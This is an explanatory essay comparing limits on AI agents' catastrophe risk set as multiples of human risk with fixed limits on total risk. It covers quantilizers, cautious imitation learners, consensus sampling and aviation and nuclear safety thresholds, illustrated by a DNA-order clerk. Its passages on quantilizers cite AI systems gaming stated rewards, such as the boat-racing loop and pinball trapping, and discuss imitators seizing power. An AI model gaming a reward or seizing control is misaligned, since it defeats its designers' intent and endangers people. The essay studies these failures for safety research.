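# Human-relative and absolute limits on the risk of catastrophe from AI agents

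## Terms and arithmetic for comparing an AI agent's risk with a human's

An AI agent is a software system that pursues a goal by taking actions itself, such as running programs, sending messages or approving orders. Researchers and regulators have proposed different ways to limit the risk that such an agent causes a catastrophe. Under some proposals, the agent may be at most a fixed number of times as dangerous as a person in the same position. Others set a numerical limit on the risk per hour, per year or in total, regardless of how dangerous people have been.

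A company that makes DNA to order for laboratories might have a clerk check each order before it ships, in case the sequence comes from a dangerous pathogen or the customer is not a real laboratory. Suppose the company replaces the clerk with an AI agent, and the agent's developer promises that it is at most 100 times as likely as a person to let through an order that leads to a catastrophe. The risk per order may still be low. If a person would make this mistake once in ten billion orders, the agent would make it at most once in a hundred million.

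The developer still hasn't said whether the agent's limit is a hundred times the human risk per order or per year. These differ because the agent may get through a clerk's yearly load in an afternoon. The developer also hasn't said which person the agent is compared with. It could be a careful clerk with ten years in the job, a tired one on a Friday, or the average of everyone who has ever held the post, including the rare one who would pass a dangerous order on purpose. And the developer may sell one copy of the agent or ten thousand, because the promised multiple applies to each copy and doesn't limit their combined risk. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), a chapter of the US standards agency's guidance on AI, calls for some baseline of comparison wherever an AI system is meant to replace human activity. It also says such baselines are hard to set because AI systems carry out different tasks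 from people and perform tasks differently.

### What the standards limit

NIST defines risk as a composite of an event's probability and the severity of its consequences. A catastrophe is a harm too large or too permanent to repair, such as mass death or a lasting loss of human control over AI systems. California's SB 53 (2025), a law on developers of the most advanced AI models, defines "catastrophic risk" using a lower threshold of more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of property damage, from a single incident. Some harms above that threshold are repairable, since a city can rebuild after a billion-dollar loss. The law also requires the risk to be "foreseeable and material" but doesn't specify a probability.

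The exposure and leverage of the agent's work both affect the likelihood. Exposure is the number of actions, hours or other units over which risk accumulates; for the clerk it is the number of orders checked. Leverage is how much one action can change in the world. A clerk who approves an order releases one parcel with one action, whereas an agent with permission to edit the screening rules could, also with one action, release every parcel of that kind until somebody noticed.

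Now write *h* for the human's risk of catastrophe per action, *p* for the agent's, and *k* for the risk multiple, the factor by which the agent may exceed the human. A relative standard is a rule of the form

*p* ≤ *k* × *h*.

An absolute standard limits the probability of catastrophe to a stated number, *T*. Applied to everything the agent does over *N* actions, it is the rule

(chance of at least one catastrophe in *N* actions) ≤ *T*.

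The exposure *N* appears only in the absolute rule. If the developer sells ten times as many copies, the left side of the absolute rule grows about tenfold, as long as that side remains small, and the relative rule doesn't change. A developer can include exposure in a relative standard by stating the standard per year instead of per action, but must then specify whether the comparison is with a year of one clerk's work or a year of work by all the clerks the agent replaced.

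Both kinds of rule are older than AI. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) mentions a principle in European transport regulation that a new system may introduce no more risk than the existing state of the art, which amounts to a relative standard with a multiple of one. Its example of an absolute standard comes from American aviation, where the probability of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. Because this limit is a rate, the rule permits twice as many such failures if people fly twice as many hours. An absolute standard of this kind limits total risk only if exposure is also capped.

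Marginal risk, a term that AI developers increasingly use, is the risk a system adds to what would exist without it. It is a difference, whereas the risk multiple is a ratio, so the two measures can rank agents differently. An agent that multiplies a one-in-a-billion risk by 100 adds about one chance in ten million, while an agent that doubles a one-in-a-hundred risk adds one percentage point, which is far worse despite the smaller multiple.

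The risk tolerance, *T*, is the highest level of risk that a decision-maker will accept. AI developers seldom write one down. According to Ziosi and colleagues, they usually have capability thresholds instead, which are levels of performance that trigger extra safeguards. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a scored review of companies' safety policies, gives one developer 10% on whether it defines its tolerance at least in words. The company refers to "severe harm" without defining it and commits to bringing risk to an "acceptable" level. It has no acceptance criteria for misalignment, the danger that a system pursues goals its developers did not intend. The review recommends a maximum expressed as probability and severity, and adds that the company will operate with some tolerance whether or not it states one. That seems right, and it also applies to relative standards.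 Someone who accepts a multiple of 100 has accepted some level of risk, but cannot know what level without an estimate of *h*.

### How a small risk accumulates

Suppose that each action has the same probability *p* of causing a catastrophe and that the actions are independent, meaning that the outcome of one has no bearing on the outcome of another. The chance that a single action passes without catastrophe is 1 − *p*. The chance that all *N* of them do is 1 − *p* multiplied by itself *N* times. What remains is the chance of at least one catastrophe:

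1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

When *N* × *p* is small, this is very nearly *N* × *p*. With a risk of one in a million per action and ten thousand actions, the shortcut gives 1% and the exact formula gives 0.995%. With a million actions, *N* × *p* is no longer small, and the shortcut gives 100% when the exact figure is about 63%.

Home buyers meet the same arithmetic. In the United States a "100-year flood" is one with a 1% chance of happening in any given year, and the name leads people to think of it as somebody else's problem. Yet a house on land with that level of risk has a 26% chance of flooding at least once during a 30-year mortgage, as the US Geological Survey's *100-Year Flood* (2010) points out. (The shortcut would give 30%.)

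The flood records also show how the formula, which assumes that *p* is constant, can mislead. Dams on the Green River in Washington made its floods smaller, and building around Boneyard Creek in Illinois made the floods there larger, so the old records gave the wrong risk in both places. An agent's *p* can likewise change when its developer updates the agent or a customer gives it new permissions.

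Independence is the less reliable assumption for software. Copies of one agent share their flaws, and a shared flaw can produce correlated failure, in which many copies or actions go wrong together from a common cause. In the extreme case, the chance of at least one failure among a thousand copies is lower than the formula gives, but any failure involves all thousand. Whether or not failures are independent, *N* × *p* is an upper limit on the chance of at least one, because the chance that at least one of several events happens can never exceed the sum of their separate chances.

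The chance of at least one catastrophe is a more useful measure than the average number. A homeowner can repair the house after a flood and face the next thirty years on the same terms, but nobody can do that after a catastrophe in the strict sense, so it makes little difference how many more were expected.

For the DNA company, the multiple per action differs from the multiple per year if the agent works at a different pace from the clerk. While the total risks are small, the yearly multiple is the multiple per action times the ratio of the agent's exposure to the clerk's. An agent that is 100 times as risky per order and handles ten times as many orders is about 1,000 times as risky per year.

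### Quantilizers

In 2015 Jessica Taylor, a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit, proposed the quantilizer, the best-known attempt to build a fixed multiple into an agent. A quantilizer ranks the actions in a base distribution by how well they serve its stated goal, then picks at random from the best fraction *q*. The base distribution gives the probability of each action under the comparison behaviour. The example in *New paper*, MIRI's notice announcing Taylor's work, is a set of actions weighted by how likely a human is to perform them.

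Suppose the clerk has a backlog of orders late on a Friday, and the stated goal is to clear as many as possible by the end of the day. The table lists ten things a clerk might do, ranked from most orders cleared to fewest. The *q* = 1 column gives the invented probability that a clerk would do each, and the other columns give the probabilities for quantilizers built on that clerk.

| Action, ranked by orders cleared | *q* = 1 (the clerk) | *q* = 0.5 | *q* = 0.1 | *q* = 0.01 |
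|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everything unread | 1% | 2% | 10% | 100% |
| Check first-time customers only | 4% | 8% | 40% | 0 |
| Check a random sample | 5% | 10% | 50% | 0 |
| Run the screening software, wave through doubtful cases | 10% | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| Run the software, hold whatever it flags | 15% | 30% | 0 | 0 |
| Run the software, read each flagged order | 20% | 30% | 0 | 0 |
| Also telephone the customers concerned | 15% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
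| Also ask a colleague for a second opinion | 15% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Check every order by hand | 10% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Leave the backlog until Monday | 5% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The column for *q* = 0.1 is found by adding up the clerk's probabilities from the top of the list until they reach 10%, which takes three actions (1%, 4% and 5%). The quantilizer chooses among those three in the clerk's proportions, so each is ten times as likely as it is for the clerk. "The best tenth" therefore means a tenth of the clerk's probability, which need not be a tenth of the actions on the list. At *q* = 0.5, the first five actions account for 35 of the 50 percentage points, so only 15 of the sixth action's 20 points count.

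With *q* = 1, the quantilizer keeps the whole list and purely imitates the clerk. As *q* approaches 0, it becomes a maximizer and takes the highest-scoring action a clerk might ever choose. It never takes an action that no clerk would take, whatever the value of *q*. No action becomes more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was for the human, so a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 implements the developer's promise of "at most 100 times". That promise protects people only where the human rate is already very low, as the top row of the table shows. If a clerk would do a reckless thing once in a hundred Fridays, an agent allowed 100 times that rate may do it every Friday.

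Taylor wanted such an agent because a stated goal may leave out costs its designers failed to foresee. MIRI gives the example of a system told to make money on the stock market, which does so without regard to whether it causes a crash. Smaller cases have already happened. Carey's *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (2019) describes a program trained for a high score in a boat-racing game, which circled one spot to hit the same boost repeatedly and never finished the race. Simulated creatures that researchers evolved for walking speed grew large legs and fell over. In the table, the goal counts orders but not pathogens, so the most dangerous action comes first.

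If designers could list the costs missing from a goal, they would add them. The quantilizer relies on the idea that human behaviour already reflects many of these costs. Clerks, for example, rarely approve orders unread, because they know what a bad order could do, even if their targets don't mention it. Carey's condition for the method is that human demonstrations must supply whatever the designer leaves out of the goal. If they do, choosing at random among good options is safer than searching for the best one. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of unsolved problems in the theory of agents, compares this to taking a random apple from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. The apple is very likely sound, whereas a determined search using a faulty measure could select only bad ones.

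*Embedded Agency* also asks where a trusted distribution would come from and how anyone would choose the acceptable level of risk. The second question is the earlier one about risk tolerance, which the design leaves unanswered. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind's account of its safety research, does not expect quantilizers to be cost-effective, because they restrict all of an agent's planning and execution. Even if nobody ever deploys one, the quantilizer is still the most exact version of "at most *k* times as risky as a human", and the argument for a fixed multiple is easiest to examine in that form.

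### Three positions on the limit

Few authors defend the following positions in exactly these words, and many combine parts of them. On the relative view, an agent is acceptable if its risk stays within a known, modest multiple of the risk a human poses, even if nobody can quantify either risk, because people already live with the risk from other people. On the absolute view, the limit should apply to the total risk across every copy and every action, because the overall chance of a catastrophe is what matters to the people in danger. On the view that weighs risk against benefit, no fixed limit of either kind suits every case, because the acceptable risk depends on what the agent achieves and what would happen without it.

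## The case for a fixed multiple of human risk

The most exact argument for the relative view is a theorem about quantilizers. As MIRI reports, Taylor proved that for any non-negative cost function, a quantilizer's expected cost is at most 1/*q* times the expected cost of drawing an action from the base distribution. A cost function assigns each action a number for any harm the stated goal leaves out, and the expected cost is the average of those numbers, weighted by each action's probability.

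### Deriving the guarantee

Write *B*(*a*) for the probability that the clerk at the DNA company takes action *a*, *Q*(*a*) for the probability that the quantilizer takes it, and *c*(*a*) for its cost. Because no action becomes more than 1/*q* times as likely as it is for the clerk, every action satisfies

*Q*(*a*) ≤ *B*(*a*) / *q*.

Multiply both sides by the cost. Because the cost is never negative, the inequality still points the same way:

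*Q*(*a*) × *c*(*a*) ≤ *B*(*a*) × *c*(*a*) / *q*.

Summing over all the actions turns the left side into the quantilizer's expected cost and the right side into the clerk's expected cost divided by *q*, which gives the guarantee. None of these steps requires knowing *c*. If *c* is the probability that an action leads to a catastrophe, the two expected costs are the agent's risk *p* and the human's risk *h*, and the result is *p* ≤ *h*/*q*, which is the relative standard with a risk multiple of 1/*q*.

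Suppose that on the Friday with the backlog, approving everything unread has a hidden cost of 1,000, checking only first-time customers costs 10, checking a random sample costs 20, and the other seven actions cost nothing. The clerk takes these three actions with probabilities of 1%, 4% and 5%, for an expected cost of 10 + 0.4 + 1 = 11.4. The quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 takes them with probabilities of 10%, 40% and 50%, for an expected cost of 114. The ratio is exactly ten because all the cost falls on actions that the quantilizer keeps. If telephoning customers also had a hidden cost, the clerk's expected cost would rise but the quantilizer's would not, so the ratio would be lower.

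No agent, however clever, can take an action more often than the cap allows and still keep the guarantee, because the guarantee has to hold for every cost function, including one that puts the whole cost on that action. Suppose an agent with a promised multiple of ten approves everything unread 30% of the time, while the clerk does so 1% of the time. If that action costs 100 and every other action costs nothing, the clerk's expected cost is 1 and the agent's is 30, which is above the promised limit of 10. The same argument applies to any action *a* that an agent takes with a probability above *B*(*a*)/*q*. If *a* costs 1/*B*(*a*) and every other action costs nothing, the clerk's expected cost is 1 and the agent's is more than 1/*q*. Within these caps, an agent best serves its stated goal by raising the probabilities of the top-ranked actions to their maximum and dropping the other actions,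 which is what a quantilizer does.

Some natural alternatives fail this test. A designer might score each action by a weighted sum of how well it serves the goal and how human it looks, then have the agent take the highest-scoring action. Carey points out that when actions vary continuously, as with the angle of a steering wheel, a human has zero probability of choosing any exact value. An agent that always picks a single value therefore exceeds the human probability by an infinite factor, which leaves no limit on the hidden harm it could do.

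### Why a multiple might be enough

The case for this standard rests mainly on its applying to every cost function. Setting a limit on total risk requires estimating the probability of catastrophe by all routes, including those nobody has thought of. The multiple covers unimagined routes automatically, because if clerks almost never take the action that would trigger a catastrophe, the agent almost never takes it either.

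The standard also works without an estimate of *h*, which is useful because catastrophes are too rare to count. If a clerk lets through a catastrophic order once in ten billion, a company that ships a million orders a year would expect to wait 10,000 years for the first one. The developer can still enforce the cap, because it limits how often the agent takes each action relative to the clerk, regardless of what the action leads to.

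The base distribution is also as cautious as the people it describes, but no more so. In one of MIRI's examples, a system asked to reduce deaths from cancer could do so by making another fatal illness more common. No one has to forbid this, because hardly any human would try it, so the base distribution gives it almost no weight. MIRI makes the same point about delegating to another program. An agent content with a good result might still build a maximizer to get it, whereas a quantilizer avoids doing so if such delegation is very unusual in its base distribution. That was a safer assumption when Taylor wrote than it is now that people routinely delegate work to AI agents.

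The remaining reason is that society already lives with the risk from people. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, apply this to programs that learn to imitate humans. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept human extinction if they did. A program that took control and accepted extinction would be an extremely poor imitation of a human, and an advanced imitator should imitate humans well. Cohen and Hutter answer six objections. One, which they trace to David Krueger, is that the simplest explanation of some human actions may be that those actions achieve a goal optimally, so a learner would pursue that goal by optimal and ruthless means. They reply that a learner clever enough to take over the world could tell human planning from optimal planning, since no human has ever planned optimally.

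Their argument supports a multiple of one, but it doesn't easily extend to a multiple of 100. A record with no takeovers fits a rate of one in a trillion lives as well as one in a hundred billion, and multiplying by 100 doesn't remove that uncertainty. The good record is also partly due to inability. Cohen and Hutter consider the worry that an imitator might act out a story about an AI that seizes power, and observe that the story can't contain a plan that works because its human author doesn't know how to take over the world. A faithful copy has this ignorance as well as the restraint, but a quantilizer has less of the ignorance because it favours unusually effective plans that a human would hit on only by luck.

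An older, informal version of the case appears in the forum post *Just Imitate Humans?*, which calls running learned human policies on computers "pretty safe". The post gives as reasons for optimism that these policies could run much faster than human thought and that people could make very many of them. But greater speed and numbers also mean more actions, and so more chances for catastrophe, which a fixed multiple of human risk per action doesn't account for.

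### When a quantilizer is the right choice

Carey worked out when the guarantee is worth having. In his 2019 paper, an agent's true performance is the stated reward plus an implicit reward that the designer left out. The human demonstrations count as adequate if the human's average hidden loss is no more than some number *m*. If the implicit part can only be a loss, a quantilizer's true performance is on average at least

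(its average stated reward) − *m*/*q*.

Lowering *q* increases both the first term and the deduction. In the table, the backlog is 250 orders, the stated reward is the number cleared, and the clerk's hidden loss averages the equivalent of two orders. All the figures are invented.

| *q* | Average orders cleared | Largest average hidden loss | Guaranteed result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the clerk) | 100 | 2 | 98 |
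| 0.5 | 130 | 4 | 126 |
| 0.1 | 160 | 20 | 140 |
| 0.01 | 250 | 200 | 50 |

The guaranteed result is highest at *q* = 0.1. If the clerk's hidden loss were 20 instead of 2, the guaranteed results would be 80, 90, −40 and −1,750, and the best choice would be *q* = 0.5. So the multiple holds without any estimate of human risk, but choosing a sensible multiple requires one.

The ranking also depends on the range of possible hidden rewards. Suppose no action could lose more than the equivalent of 50 orders. Then an agent that clears all 250 orders is sure of at least 200, which beats every row of the table. Carey proved that when hidden losses have a limit and hidden gains have none, the best guarantee comes from either pure maximizing or pure imitation, never from a quantilizer in between. Such a limit is realistic for most office work but not for work that could cause a catastrophe, where the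 case for a quantilizer is strongest.

Carey's conditions for a real task, which build on Taylor's, are more demanding. The demonstrations must fill the gaps in the stated goal, and doing better than a human by a small factor 1/*q* must be enough. The agent must also not make enormous unseen benefits rarer. Finally, the stated reward must rise steeply enough across the things humans do to make departing from imitation worthwhile.

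Because the multiple must be small, the method suits only some tasks. If a clerk would come up with a successful plan once in 100 tries, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 that ranks plans correctly will always succeed, but its risk of catastrophe could be up to 100 times the clerk's. If the clerk would succeed once in a million tries, reliable success requires a multiple of a million. The multiple grows with the difficulty of the task, so the limit is least reassuring for the tasks where people most want a superhuman agent.

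Carey also tried quantilizers in three simple games, each with a stated reward that differed from the true score:

- In Mountain Car, a car between two hills should reach a finish line quickly, but the stated reward was its distance to the right. The demonstrations were 901 runs that the experimenter played by hand.
- In Hopper, a simulated robot should travel forward without falling, but the stated reward was how far it leaned forward. Carey and a student volunteer recorded 3,835 runs in about four hours.
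- In Video Pinball, the stated reward was the game's own score, while the true score subtracted a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers, where it can bounce for points indefinitely. An existing dataset of human play supplied 380 runs.

For each game, the quantilizer was a neural network that learned to imitate only the best fraction *q* of the runs, ranked by stated reward, with *q* between 0.01 and 0.5. Carey compared it with a network that imitated all the runs and with a program that learned by trial and error to maximize the stated reward, and repeated the training with five random seeds.

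The maximizers gamed the stated reward in all three games. The car stayed on the right-hand hill, the robot leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball player trapped the ball. The quantilizers got better true scores than the maximizers in every game, but did less well against plain imitation. In Hopper, the quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 was substantially better than the imitator, but those with larger *q* were not. In the other two games, the quantilizers were somewhat worse than the imitator, even though quantilizing should have worked best in Video Pinball, the only game that met the theorem's condition on hidden rewards.

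Carey says practice may differ from theory because the networks saw only a sample of human play and only approximated the best part of it. The sample must have mattered in pinball, where the best 1% of the 380 runs is only about four runs. These small experiments from 2019 are some evidence that quantilizing reduces gaming of a stated goal, but they provide little evidence about catastrophes, because none of the games contained a harm so rare that humans almost never cause it.

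### Learning the human's limits while acting

Nobody has a list of a real clerk's probabilities, so an agent has to learn them. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) presents a learner that starts without this knowledge and acquires it while acting. Earlier theory had assumed that the world restarts, as if a driving program got a new car after each crash. This learner gets no restarts, so it has to avoid serious mistakes even while it is learning.

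The learner begins with a set of candidate models of the human, each with a prior weight, which is the learner's initial confidence that the model is correct. Whenever the human acts, the learner raises the weights of the models that gave that action a high probability and lowers the weights of the others. It then ranks the models by weight and considers each model whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. With a smaller α, the learner considers more models.

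For each possible action, the learner finds the lowest probability that any of these leading models gives it, and takes the action with that probability. Suppose two leading models remain. According to one, the clerk would approve the current order with probability 70% and hold it with probability 30%. The other gives 40% and 60%. The learner then approves with probability 40%, holds with probability 30%, and asks the clerk to decide with the remaining 30%. It asks less often as the models come to agree.

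Cohen and colleagues tested this on a toy problem. A travel agent passes on restaurant preferences for three clients, who quit once the recommendations clearly stop matching their tastes. The learner had about half a million models of the travel agent and an α of 10^−14. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked for help about 487 times per run, and no client quit.

The main safety result is their Theorem 5, which they call "Preserving Unlikeliness". Let *P* be the probability that some bad event happens within *t* steps if the human chooses every action. With the learner in charge, the probability that the event happens while the true model of the human stays among the leading models throughout is at most

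*t*²*s* / [ln(*t*²*s* / 27*P*) − 3 ln ln(1 + (*t*²*s* / 27*P*)^(1/3))]³.

Here *s* is the number of available actions × α^−3 × (24/*w* + 12), and *w* is the prior weight of the true model. The theorem assumes that the true model is in the collection, which Cohen and colleagues concede is often unrealistic. It also assumes fairness, meaning that the world and the human react to an action in the same way whether the learner or the human chose it. α must also be well below *w*, which the designer must estimate.

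As *P* shrinks, this bound falls only in rough inverse proportion to the cube of |log *P*|, so squaring an already tiny *P* cuts the bound to about an eighth. The ratio of the bound to *P* therefore grows without limit, which means the bound is not a fixed multiple of *P*.

The reason is that the learner asks for help. Suppose the first model in the example above is the true one, so the clerk alone would hold the order 30% of the time. The learner chooses to hold it 30% of the time. Another 30% of the time it asks the clerk, who then holds it 30% of the time, so the total is 39%, or 1.3 times the clerk's rate. In general, an action can become up to 1 + *θ* times as likely as under the human, where *θ* is the probability of asking. These factors multiply from step to step, so even if *θ* is only 1%, a particular sequence of a thousand actions can become up to about 21,000 times as likely.

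An example shows how little the bound can promise. Take two actions, a prior weight of 0.1 on the true model, α = 0.01 and 1,000 steps. Then

*s* = 2 × 1,000,000 × (240 + 12) = 504,000,000,

and *t*²*s* is about 5.04 × 10^14. Since every probability is at most 1, the bound is informative only if it is below 1, so the expression in square brackets must exceed the cube root of 5.04 × 10^14, which is about 79,600. The smaller logarithmic terms almost exactly cancel, which leaves the condition that *P* is below about e^−79,600, or 10^−34,600. For comparison, the chance that a fair coin lands heads 1,000 times in a row is about 10^−301. To bring the bound down to 1%, *P* would have to be below about e^−369,000.

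Even then, the theorem applies only if the true model stays among the leading ones. Cohen and colleagues prove that the probability of this is at least 1 − α/*w*, which is 90% in the example. That leaves up to a 10% chance that the theorem doesn't apply, which is far too high when the risk is catastrophe. Reducing α to 10^−7 would lower that chance to one in a million, but *P* would then have to be below about e^−8,000,000,000. Training the learner on human actions beforehand helps by raising the weight of the true model. But even if that weight rose almost to 1, so that α = 0.1 gave the same 90% coverage, *P* would still have to be below about e^−4,200.

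The learner may behave much better than the theorem guarantees. It did in the travel example, where α was so small that the bound would have been useless. The theorem is informative when *P* is exactly zero, because the bound is then also zero. If the human would never do something and the true model stays among the leading ones, the learner won't do it either.

Risk is again limited to a fixed multiple of the human's if the learner declines to act instead of asking. The learner is never more likely than the human to choose a given action, as long as the true model is among its leading models. Because of this property, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, propose the same cautious learner as a baseline for more ambitious agents, though they know of no practical way to compute it.

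*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025) derives a multiple by letting the method abstain, in a setting with several AI models and no human. The method draws an output from one of *k* models, chosen at random. It accepts the output with a probability equal to the average of the *s* lowest probabilities that the models give it (*s* is now a number of models), divided by the average over all *k*. After *R* rejections it returns nothing. In any one round, the chance of producing a given output is therefore the average of those *s* lowest probabilities, and over *R* rounds it is at most *R* times that. Suppose three of five models would produce a dangerous output once in a billion times and the other two would produce it half the time. With *s* = 3 and *R* = 10, the method produces it at most once in 100 million times, and nobody has to know which three models are safe. However, the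 method sometimes gives no answer, and this happens more often as *R* falls.

Other work compares the agent with the human by subtraction. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), an agent acts alone in situations close to ones it has already asked about and otherwise consults a mentor. The aim is for the agent to avoid catastrophe nearly as well as the mentor, with a total shortfall that goes to zero as the period of operation grows. But a small shortfall can still make the agent's risk a large multiple of the mentor's. If the mentor's risk is one in a billion, a shortfall of one in a thousand makes the agent about a million times as risky.

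Cohen and colleagues argue that the multiple still matters, because people should be much less concerned when an event's chance rises from 1% to 2% than when it rises from one in a billion to 1%. Both changes add about one percentage point, but the first doubles the risk and the second multiplies it by ten million. People tolerate events that have a one-in-ten chance, and in a world that humans largely run, they keep most devastating events below 1%. An event that almost never happens under human control may be rare for a very good reason, and its harm could be far worse than anything people are used to.

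This is a good argument when nobody knows how bad the event would be, because human avoidance is then evidence about its severity. It is no longer persuasive once the severity is known. If both events are the same pandemic with the same death toll, each change adds one percentage point to its probability, and the people at risk have no reason to mind one more than the other. The case for a multiple is therefore stronger for unforeseen dangers than for named ones such as the release of a pathogen.

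### Benefits that the multiple leaves out

Taylor raised a problem that remains even if the base distribution is perfect. The guarantee assumes that hidden effects are only harmful, but ordinary actions may have large hidden effects in both directions. A routine decision can set off a long chain of consequences, some terrible and some wonderful, which roughly cancel out when a person makes it. A quantilizer may multiply the harms by up to 1/*q* and lose the offsetting benefits. MIRI's summary lists ordinary actions that tend to have very high or very low value, along with repeated decisions, among the cases where quantilizers behave poorly.

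Suppose, for example, that the clerk uses the three quickest ways to clear Friday's backlog a tenth of the time in total, and that each does 90 units of hidden harm. The slower ways do 10 units of hidden good, because a clerk who reads orders and telephones customers sometimes uncovers a theft or a forged licence that would have led to disaster elsewhere. The clerk's average harm and average good are both 9 units, so the net effect is zero. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 uses only the three quick methods. Its average harm is 90 units, ten times the clerk's, as the guarantee allows, and its average good is zero.

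The cap applies to the catastrophes an agent causes, not to the total number that occur, because the clerk prevents some that other people would have caused. Carey extended the guarantee to hidden benefits that have a known upper limit, with a further deduction of (1/*q* − 1) times that limit. With a limit of 10 units and *q* = 0.1, the deduction is 90, which is what the quantilizer in the example loses. Carey also proved that if hidden effects have no limit in either direction, any departure from the human's probabilities can be arbitrarily bad, so only exact imitation, with a multiple of one, keeps a guarantee.

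## The case for a fixed limit on total risk

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the standard textbook on AI, compares building AI systems more powerful than people to boarding an aircraft. He told Damian Whitworth in *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* that this aircraft carries the whole world, has never had a test flight and will never land, so it has to work perfectly for ever. Passengers on such a flight would want to know the chance of a crash.

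Nobody can recover from a catastrophe in the strict sense, so the argument for an absolute standard concerns the chance that agents cause even one, across everything they do. A pandemic is just as bad for the people it kills if the pathogen came from the one careful approval in a billion that went wrong as it would be if the approval had been reckless.

The danger also falls on people who never agreed to it. A rock climber accepts a risk for the pleasure of climbing, but a farmer who has never used a computer bears as much extinction risk as an AI company's shareholders without having been asked. Russell made this complaint at a summit in New Delhi, where he accused governments of letting private companies "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth" (Bove, 2026, *Big Tech execs playing 'Russian roulette' in the AI arms race*). Since nobody can get the consent of eight billion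 people individually, a public limit on total risk is the nearest practical substitute.

A fixed limit on total risk can also be divided among developers. If a government accepted one chance in 100 million of catastrophe per year from all AI agents together, and ten developers sold them, it could allow each developer one chance in a billion. If each developer instead promised "at most 100 times a clerk's risk", the government couldn't calculate the total without also knowing the clerk's risk and the number of orders.

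### Where aviation's one in a billion comes from

Aviation regulators have divided up risk in this way since the 1960s, which is how they arrived at the familiar limit of one in a billion per flight-hour. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) recounts the history in an appendix to *System Design and Analysis* (2024), its guidance for aircraft manufacturers. British regulators working on the supersonic airliner Concorde took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight-hours, and roughly estimated that hazards in aircraft systems caused 10% of them. They concluded that Concorde's systems should cause less than one severe accident per ten million flight-hours.

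Checking a design against that figure meant analysing every hazard on the aircraft together, which proved onerous and somewhat impractical. The regulators instead assumed that an aircraft has no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions, meaning states such as a total loss of control that one or more system failures could bring about. They gave each condition an equal share of the total:

10^−7 / 100 = 10^−9 per flight-hour.

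One in a billion is therefore a limit on each way of crashing. If an aircraft had 300 ways of crashing, each exactly at the limit, every one would pass, but the total risk would be 3 × 10^−7, three times what the British regulators wanted. The FAA warns that its figures are not goals or expectations for accident rates. Anyone applying the number to AI would need to know how many ways an agent can cause a catastrophe, and a general-purpose agent may have far more than 100.

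This absolute limit began as a relative one. *AMJ25.1309 Change15*, the European counterpart of the FAA's guidance, explains that it seemed reasonable that systems in new designs should cause serious accidents no more often than systems in existing aircraft did. That is a risk multiple of one relative to the existing fleet. The International Federation of Airworthiness instead compares the overall objective, one fatal accident per million flight hours, to the length of a human life. Someone who lives to 100 lives about 876,000 hours. On this comparison, an hour of flight should be about as likely to end in a fatal accident as an average hour of a 100-year life is to be the last.

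The limit became absolute because the regulators wrote down the result and kept it. The values have not changed since Concorde, because the FAA considers the safety achieved in service acceptable. If the rule had stayed relative to the current fleet, several years of high accident rates would have loosened it.

The FAA's limits also become stricter as the effects of a failure become worse:

| Class of failure condition | Typical effect | Highest probability per flight-hour |
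|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, or some discomfort for passengers | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | A significant loss of safety margin, possibly with injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a small number of people other than the crew | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion |

Each step makes the limit 100 times stricter. The steps stop at the loss of one aircraft because no aircraft failure is likely to kill millions of people.

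The regulation itself contains none of these numbers. It requires a catastrophic failure condition to be "extremely improbable", which the FAA defines as not expected to occur in the total operational life of all aircraft of a given type. That definition accounts for the type's total flying hours, whereas the number is only a rate per hour. Suppose a type flies 50 million hours in total. A condition with a probability of exactly one in a billion per hour has about a 5% chance of ever occurring, so an engineer could fairly say it isn't expected to occur. With 100 such conditions, however, the expected number of occurrences is five. The FAA also assesses one type of aircraft at a time, so its rule doesn't cap the total risk across all types. An AI regulator that approved each developer's agent separately would likewise set no cap on the total risk across all agents.

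The FAA also does not rely on the calculated probability alone. In general, no single failure may lead to a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is, and a calculated probability of one in a billion does not count if experience indicates that the failure can happen. For equipment such as emergency exits and slides, the FAA requires particular design features or reliability tests instead, because it found that too many factors affect an evacuation for anyone to determine a probability. The DNA company could have a similar rule that no dangerous order can ship on a single approval, whether from a person or an AI agent. Such a rule would reduce the risk even if nobody could calculate by how much.

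### Limits that tighten as deaths rise

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), a study from the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes two limits used in British nuclear regulation. A plant is unacceptable if it gives a member of the public more than one chance in 10,000 of dying per year of operation. Below one in a million, the risk is "broadly acceptable". Many industries require companies operating between two such limits to keep the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which means making improvements until the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit. Critics say this requirement is vague, encourages excessive caution and stifles innovation.

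These limits protect individuals, and by themselves they would be a poor guide to the risk of catastrophe. Suppose AI agents gave every person on Earth a one-in-a-million chance of dying each year, the boundary of "broadly acceptable" risk. That could mean about 8,000 deaths a year in scattered accidents, or a one-in-a-million chance each year of everyone dying at once. Each person's risk and the expected number of deaths are the same in both cases, but only the second could end humanity, with a probability of about one in 10,000 per century.

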